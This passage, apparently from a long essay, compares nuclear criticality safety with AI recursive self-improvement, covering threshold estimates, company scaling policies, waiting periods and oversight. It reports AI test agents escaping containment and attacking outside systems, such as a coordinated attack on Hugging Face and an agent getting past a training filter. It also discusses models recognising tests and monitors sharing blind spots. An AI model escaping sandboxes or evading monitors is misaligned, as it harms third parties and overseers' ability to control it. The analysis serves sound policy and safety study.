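Burtsev also simulated several strengths of feedback. Without feedback, his model reaches human-level AI after 24 years, a date he took from expert surveys, and a much more capable "superintelligence" 72 years later. With weak feedback, R stays below 1 throughout, but human-level AI still arrives almost three years sooner. With the strongest feedback, it arrives after 4.5 years, and superintelligence follows within six months. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different outcomes, and nobody has measured a, χ or σ, so these results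 are not forecasts. In the simulations, AI keeps improving even when R is below 1 because people keep working on it, whereas a chain reaction in a subcritical pile dies away without a neutron source.

A group of companies could cross the threshold together even if none crossed it alone. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three developers each have an R below 1, but they learn so much from one another's advances that the group's R exceeds 1. Similarly, narrow tanks of uranium solution that are each subcritical can become critical together if they stand too close. A company that measured only its own feedback could miss that the group had crossed the threshold.

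### What Anthropic's index measures

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale devised by the research institute Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26% of the work was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at or above AL3, where Claude collaborates closely with people, and none was at AL5.

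According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several degrees of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic therefore used its own product to rate itself. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

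Even a perfect rating would measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would run about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because people also work faster on tasks where Claude only collaborates, or smaller if supervision takes much time. The Decoder, a German technology site, reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

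The company made a more useful statement in its August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the report says AI has made internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This too is the company's own judgement. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, has criticised earlier claims of this kind. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that staff surveys about AI's effects are hard to calibrate, and that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it.

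Spending on AI research assistants is also rising quickly. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, shows that the company's median researcher went from spending almost nothing a day on coding agents in February to about $600 a day in late August. The chart does not show what the researchers got for the money.

Two papers from October 2026 set a stricter test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes greater AI participation in research from a sustained process in which each cycle adds to the capacity for the next. *From Grind to Grasp* asks whether a system helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, and whether such gains continue over a series of systems. Neither Anthropic's index nor OpenAI's spending shows whether this is happening.

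### Nine per cent against a threshold of fifteen

The most direct estimate of the feedback comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate by itself if staff and computing power stopped growing. It would if the product of three quantities exceeded 1:

- The return to research. Software efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, by their reading of the data, which gives a return of 1.
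- The gain in capability from more efficient software. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimate that the score rises 6.5 points each time efficiency grows 2.7-fold.
- The extra research effort that one more index point provides. Nobody has measured this directly.

They therefore calculated that, for the product to reach 1, the last quantity would have to be about 0.15 (1/6.5), meaning that each extra point on the index adds about 15% to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's researchers about 15% more productive.

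The estimate of the actual effect covers the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic staff later estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The product of the three quantities is then a little under 0.6, which is the nearest thing to a measured k for AI.

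Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. If research had become twice as fast over those 16 points, the figure would be about 4.4% per point, and Anthropic estimates that the speed-up was less than twofold. The 4.4% figure may somewhat understate the extra effort, because doubling the effort doesn't necessarily double the pace.

But 9% is an average, and the effect has probably been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, each would have added about 15%, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also believe the effect is rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

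The threshold is also uncertain. Published estimates of how fast software efficiency improves differ enough that the choice among them changes the answer. The table keeps the other figures fixed.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the staff survey's 9% would mean that AI had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's later statement implies less than 4.4%, which is below the threshold in every row. The evidence therefore suggests that AI was still below the threshold in mid-2026, but nobody can state the margin to within a factor of two. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

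The calculation also leaves out a slower loop. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which make better AI. Forethought's researchers thought acceleration was more likely once AI also automated chip production, and put the chance at about 75% with chip design automated and about 90% with chip manufacturing automated too. Each round of these loops takes many months or years.

### Compute, ideas and other brakes

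Heat ends most nuclear bursts by lowering k. AI progress may also have limits, one of which is that AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI reduces one of them to almost none. The total computing power needed only halves, and it can't fall much further until AI helps with the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind.

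Easy improvements may also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves software to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already achieved a 33-fold speed-up in 82 steps. METR let six AI models start from a recent record and spend up to $10,000 each. According to The Decoder, the models made only small further improvements. By METR's rough estimate, a human expert needed about 16 hours for each 1% of speed-up, and spent most of that time on ideas that didn't work.

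Computing power could be the strongest limit on AI self-improvement. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests that many algorithmic improvements deliver their full benefit only in larger training runs, so progress might stall if the supply of chips stopped growing. Politics could also slow progress. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

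Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a limit need not be low. A bullet, for example, has a maximum speed but can still kill. Forethought's researchers estimate, with wide uncertainty, that software efficiency could rise about a trillionfold before reaching physical limits. A limiting effect can also come late, as in Godiva, where heat slowed the reaction only after about forty doublings.

Those who expect acceleration also dispute the idea that AI can do only the easy work. When Anthropic compared Claude's research choices with those of human researchers, its best model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, estimated a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In 2025, METR surveyed forecasters on a narrower question, whether growth in effective computing power would triple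 by 2029. Experts gave it a 20% chance, and forecasters with strong track records gave it 8%.

The case for strong brakes rests mostly on experience with human researchers, while the case against them rests mostly on AI systems that companies have used for less than two years. METR's contest is one of the few direct tests of AI working alone. Its result supports the sceptics, but it covered only one problem, which had already been heavily optimised.

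### No neutron counter for AI

Fermi could tell how close a pile was to critical from its neutron count. If improvements behaved like neutrons, the formula for neutron multiplication, 1/(1 − k), would also apply to AI, and if AI had made research less than twice as fast, k would be below 0.5.

The neutron-counting method fails for AI because a neutron disappears when it causes a fission, while a better training method stays in use and helps every later project. Rounds of AI improvement also take too long. The neutron count in a pile settles quickly after each step, but AI research has had time for only a few rounds since coding agents appeared, so the latest systems haven't yet had their full effect.

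Researchers don't agree on which quantity to measure. Ord gives the example of chess, in which computers have improved steadily on the usual rating scale. That scale is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of winning. Growth can therefore appear to accelerate on one scale but not on another. Whether it would reach infinity is the same on both of these scales, but Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can settle that question, because the answer depends on how the feedback behaves at levels nobody has reached.

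Crossing the threshold might also go unnoticed, as crossing prompt critical nearly does in the uranium solutions of the CRAC and SILENE experiments. Rounds of AI self-improvement last months, and in Burtsev's equations the growth rate of a small gain rises smoothly from negative to positive at the threshold.

Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report how long their rounds take, especially the training of new models. Cunningham and colleagues want the companies to publish spending figures as well. They found no public data on what any company spends running AI systems as researchers.

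## How AI developers work near their own thresholds, and which nuclear lessons apply

AI developers have no equivalent of a neutron count to show how close they are to self-sustaining improvement, so their safety policies use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a company has said it will require stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one for AI that speeds up AI research. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing prospectus that it had reached this threshold.

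### Three companies, three lines

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last revised in July, contains two tests, and meeting either is enough. The first is whether Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. Anthropic must observe or expect its AI to improve twice as fast as it would without much help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate the company has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automated research explains much of the doubling, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

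Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and software efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, and a year at the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold gain. This threshold measures speed, so reaching it wouldn't show that the loop would keep going without people and new chips.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. AI reaches High for self-improvement when it helps every researcher about as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. It reaches Critical when it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or when it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running.

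Google DeepMind's September 2025 edition also had two thresholds, one for AI that has substantially sped up AI progress and one for AI that could do all the work of a Google research team at similar cost. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels in some domains to spot risks earlier, according to an update to its post (Google DeepMind, 2025).

| | Speed test | What the company requires beyond it |
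|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the pace without AI's help | Security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment tests, outside review of reports with important redactions |
| OpenAI (Critical) | Five times the 2024 pace | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than in the past | A safety case and approval by a governance body before general release |

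The gap between two and five matters. OpenAI could be moving at Anthropic's pace and be well short of its own Critical speed test.

None of the three tests works like an instrument reading. Anthropic compares benchmark scores over time and adds surveys and judgement. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that confidently ruling out its threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In July it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders makes the recommendations. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical post, points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category for which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation listed no outside evaluator. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly argues that DeepMind relies on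 internal judgement with little outside accountability.

Anthropic's July revision also specifies that the threshold is not crossed if AI makes research much faster but other things slow it down, so that the overall pace of progress stays the same. That is reasonable if whatever slows research is permanent. But something like a chip shortage could end, much as the boron strips came off the fuel at SL-1, and progress would then speed up at once.

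### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, matched each capability level with the safeguards it would require. Under the 2025 edition, Anthropic could release or store a model only if the model was far enough below the capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate the measures it expects to carry out whatever other developers do from the more demanding ones it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot follow the industry recommendations by itself. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

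Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead with a model beyond the threshold, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or the lead is gone. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will hold back until its own are at least as good. It says it remains free to pause in other cases.

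GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives qualified support to Anthropic's rewritten policy, on the grounds that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, adds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its promises if other developers made no similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi, a blogger who follows the industry closely, answers that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

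The argument for candour is fair, but neither of the new commitments applies in the most likely situation, where a rival is close behind and poorly protected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Unlike these commitments, the limit on a uranium tank does not depend on what other plants do.

### Reaching a threshold by forecast

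In its August risk report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than twofold. METR, the nonprofit that had criticised the company's earlier report, then published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on eleven weeks with the company's internal data. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

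*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with a bot, reports that by METR's calculation the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97, which left a thin margin. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the July models fell short of the threshold.

By October, METR had more evidence. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and saw no sign of a significant bottleneck ahead. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. After allowing for other uncertainties,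 METR estimated that the true speed-up was between 1.3 and 3 times.

Much of this evidence came from three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate was about 1.7 with only the earlier published figures. Anyone outside the company was therefore relying on information several months old. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic also redacted from the published account most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers go faster.

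Zinner compares three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall pace, a day after writing that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

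When a quantity can only be observed late, it makes sense to base decisions on a forecast of it. Experimenters approaching criticality do this too, but their colleagues can check their extrapolations, whereas Anthropic's forecasts remain confidential.

### Waiting periods and generation time

The company then slowed down a little. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes Amodei's essay of 30 November, Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model from November to January, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, the company was also considering changes to its policy to keep people in control of model development.

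Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period during which a newly trained model that advances the frontier may not do research on future models, except safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the wait. He compares the rule to a control rod.

Comparing a waiting period to a control rod is slightly inaccurate, because a control rod lowers k, while a waiting period lengthens each round of feedback without changing its strength, as delayed neutrons do in a reactor. The table below applies a waiting period to the last section's example, in which each round of improvement doubles research speed and takes at least three months.

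| Waiting period | Length of a round | Growth in speed per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 16 times |
| 14 days | 3.5 months | about 11 times |
| 60 days | 5 months | about 5 times |
| 90 days | 6 months | about 4 times |

These illustrations assume a gain per round, and they overstate the effect of waiting because people and older models keep working during the wait. A longer delay still helps a good deal, but the 14 days Anthropic has adopted helps little. Waiting also would not slow the fast loops, in which existing models improve through better tools and instructions.

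### Test agents that reached real systems

While Anthropic was deciding whether it had crossed its research threshold, AI agents were escaping from environments that developers thought contained them. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps.

The best documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, supposedly in isolation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on the 16th, and OpenAI worked out on the 20th that its own agents had probably been responsible.

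Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency (July 2026). Malicious code from one model ran on 15 systems. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*, Google and Meta have also reported cases since July of models doing things in tests that their developers had not planned or had forbidden, none with serious consequences.

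| Case | Barrier the developer relied on | How long until the developer disclosed or traced it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Isolation of the test agents | A week after the attack ended, and after the victim had announced it |
| Anthropic, from April | Test set-ups that staff had configured wrongly | Up to three months or so |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A filter on internet addresses during training | Within days |

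In the September case, an agent got past the filter and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that training run.

A criticality alarm detects the radiation that every chain reaction produces, and it usually sounds within seconds. An agent on the wrong network produces no such signal. In the July case, OpenAI's agents had been attacking another company for days before OpenAI connected them with the damage.

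Experts disagreed about whether the July attack crossed OpenAI's own Critical threshold. OpenAI was treating its newest model as High for hacking ability, one level below Critical. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the definition might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. A threshold is of little use for stopping work beforehand if specialists cannot agree afterwards whether a company has crossed it.

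By then OpenAI was preparing another model, Astra, and on 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave Astra and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. The company paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 1 September it declared Astra Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. The release is consistent with OpenAI's framework, which calls for safeguards at Critical rather than a halt.

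After the September incident, OpenAI said it would pause training and other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press (September 2026) instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters (September 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August.

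### Barriers that an agent can push against

For AI agents, double contingency would mean a sealed test environment plus a different kind of safeguard, such as a monitor outside it that halts the agents. Anthropic has several layers of safeguards, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers sandboxes (closed environments for running software), reviews of code changes, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and monitoring of logs.

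These layers may not be independent. Copies of one model share its abilities and habits, so if one can find a gap, the others probably can too, and in July they passed information to each other. Anthropic also plans to use AI to search its logs for trouble, and that AI could have the same blind spots as the system it monitors. The Mayak plutonium works had this problem in 1965, when both of its rules depended on a single laboratory figure. Under Anthropic's policy, if AI comes to do much of the research behind risk assessments, developers should allow for the possibility that it has manipulated the evidence.

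For AI agents, the counterpart of favourable geometry would be a limit that doesn't rely on care. The nearest thing is a computer with no physical connection to the outside, and the 2026 cases suggest developers were relying on something weaker. Anthropic's tests failed because people had set them up wrongly, and OpenAI's training run in September depended on a software filter. Amodei has since described measures to make the test environments more secure. The 14-day wait is also a limit that doesn't rely on care, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model.

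The lesson doesn't fully carry over to AI agents. Agents need connections to do most useful work, so a fully sealed one is of limited value, and the software around an agent can't be given a fixed shape the way a steel tank can. More seriously, an agent may search for a weak point because getting out helps it finish its task, whereas the walls at Novosibirsk bulged over years without anything trying to bend them. Failure rates from ordinary use are therefore a poor guide to how well a barrier will hold against an agent trying to get past it. Computer security is a better model for this part of the problem because its designers assume an intelligent opponent.

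### Changed rules and slow accumulation

JCO changed its procedure for dissolving uranium without telling the regulator. The comparable procedures in AI development include the safety policy, the set-up of each test, and the permissions given to agents.

Anthropic handles the first of these much more openly than JCO did. Its chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting a trust that oversees the company, and the company publishes each new version with a list of changes. It revised the definition of its research threshold in both April and July 2026, and publishing those revisions makes them easier to defend. But Anthropic still sets the limit it works near, whereas in the nuclear industry somebody outside production is supposed to review such changes.

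There is less evidence about test set-ups. Misconfigured tests kept producing breaches from April onward, which suggests that nobody was reliably checking them before use. Such checks would take little effort and would be worth having even if I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is far off.

The closest match between the two fields is slow accumulation, as in the Novosibirsk tanks. Anthropic's speed-up came from small gains over a year, which its staff recognised only afterwards. Unlike the Novosibirsk plant, the company keeps a running measure, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, but that may be too infrequent, because it finished training three new models between July and October. It promises a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, which helps if somebody makes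 that finding promptly.

Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep and analyse logs of all critical development work. This would be closer to a counter left running beside the tank. The company's prospectus suggests why this matters, as Anthropic warns there that it may "lose visibility across certain processes" as AI does more of the work.

### Distance and the power to stop

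Moving operators farther away protects them from radiation, which weakens with distance, but it does almost nothing for AI because software does not weaken as it travels through a network. AI developers can still apply the idea by separating test agents from real systems and new models from the public.

Holding back a release achieves only the second kind. It protects people from misuse of the model, but the model keeps working inside the company, where the 2026 breaches started. At an older nuclear plant, the equivalent would be locking the gate while workers still stood beside the tank. Developers have begun to deal with this. In a passage collected by AI for Less Suffering, Google DeepMind says that large internal deployments can also pose risks once models reach its research levels, and extends its approach to cover them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal requirements,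 covers internal use only in some cases. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that a similar document from Anthropic contains nothing binding on internal use.

Any member of a crew at the Los Alamos remote laboratory could stop an experiment. Anthropic's policy gives staff ways to report a breach of the rules, but the chief executive and the designated officer make the decisions on development, and nothing in the policy's governance section lets an engineer halt a run. OpenAI's safety group makes recommendations. The published rules therefore lack the stop-work authority that the Los Alamos crews had, though individual teams may well have it in practice.

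Both companies have shown that their leaders can order a stop, even at a real sacrifice. But stopping does less good than it does in a uranium plant. An operator who stops pouring ends the danger by keeping the next litre out, while a company that stops training still has its earlier models at work, perhaps in thousands of copies. In a case like July's, with hundreds of agents acting together, the person with the authority to stop them would also need to know that something was wrong and have a way to halt them all at once.

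### Who hears about a failure

On paper, Anthropic has adopted most of what McLaughlin and colleagues recommended about reporting without punishment. Staff can report anonymously, to more than one recipient, and if the report concerns the officer in charge of the policy, a board member receives it. The company promises to protect people who report, and it does not use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. About once a year, it also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its procedures. None of this shows how often staff use the channels or what happens to those who do.

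Companies have a mixed record of reporting to each other and to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of their breaches, and OpenAI let METR investigate. But Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back, as thezvi notes. The explanation is incomplete in the same way as blaming "human error" for the Tokaimura accident. Someone did set the tests up wrongly, but that doesn't explain why a model with an unexpected way out used it to break into strangers' computers.

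A regulator can act only on what it knows. METR is the closest thing AI has to an inspectorate, and it sees far more than the patrols that found JCO's building idle, but it reviews developers only by invitation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) carried out their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. The terms had improved by November, when Anthropic could remove non-public information but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material.

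Like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, METR cannot give orders, but Congress gave the Board a legal right to inspect, which METR lacks. GovAI notes that company frameworks have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so the law may eventually require more of what companies now do voluntarily.

### The accident ruled out in advance

The AI counterpart of the analysis that ruled out an accident at JCO is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers write them, mainly for models used inside the company. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before general release, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. OpenAI took up the idea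 for training in September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

Applying a safety case to training is better than waiting for release, because the September agent got out during a training run. Tokaimura shows the weakness of the method, because JCO's analysis was valid only while workers kept to the mass limit. A good safety case therefore needs a section on what happens if its main claim is false.

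Anthropic argues in its August report that severe hidden misalignment, meaning a model that pursues harmful aims in most situations without anyone knowing, is very unlikely. It then asks what would happen if such misalignment existed anyway, and concludes that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Nobody asked JCO this kind of second question. Anthropic's answer gives an outside reviewer a specific claim to challenge.

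### Objections to borrowing nuclear practice

Nuclear limits are based on experiments, but nobody has measured a critical point for AI self-improvement, and there is no remote site where developers could safely look for one. A waiting period of 60 or 90 days is therefore a matter of judgement, unlike the limit of 2.4 kg of uranium per batch, which was calculated.

This objection rules out only some of the lessons. Mass limits and shutdown margins can't be set without a known threshold. Change control, stop-work authority, protected reporting and inspection don't depend on one, and most of the 22 process accidents involved failures of this kind. However, favourable geometry, the safeguard with the best evidence behind it, also requires a known threshold. The nuclear practices that transfer most easily are therefore the ones whose separate effects are hardest to demonstrate.

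The possibility that AI could work against its barriers also makes safety measurements less reliable. Anthropic's risk report lists as an uncertainty that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A neutron counter's reading doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching, but if a model behaves better when it detects a test, it will look safer than it is by an unknown amount.

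Delay can harm people other than those it protects. Amodei (2026) opens *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with the medical treatments he hopes AI will bring, which a slower pace would postpone. He calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in the present race. thezvi disagrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and considers Anthropic's best practice still "woefully inadequate". Six weeks seems short compared with the years of disrupted work in the Los Alamos plutonium building.

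Competition is harder to answer. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying its next one. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to Amodei's proposed law on other grounds. He thinks that rules that only rich laboratories can afford to follow would let them shut out newcomers, and that the regulator would become the single point of failure.

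He has a point about the regulator, as the American safety board's lack of a quorum shows. But voluntary restraint has a single point of failure too, in the company's own management. JCO was also under competitive pressure, so competition is an odd reason to reject the nuclear record. It does give good reason to doubt that companies will keep to strict limits without a law that binds their rivals.

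How much ground developers would lose under a common rule depends on who stays outside it. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait set American developers back the full three months with each new model, and Chinese developers did not wait, the lead would be gone after two to four models. The actual loss per model would be smaller because research continues during the wait, but nobody has published an estimate of it.
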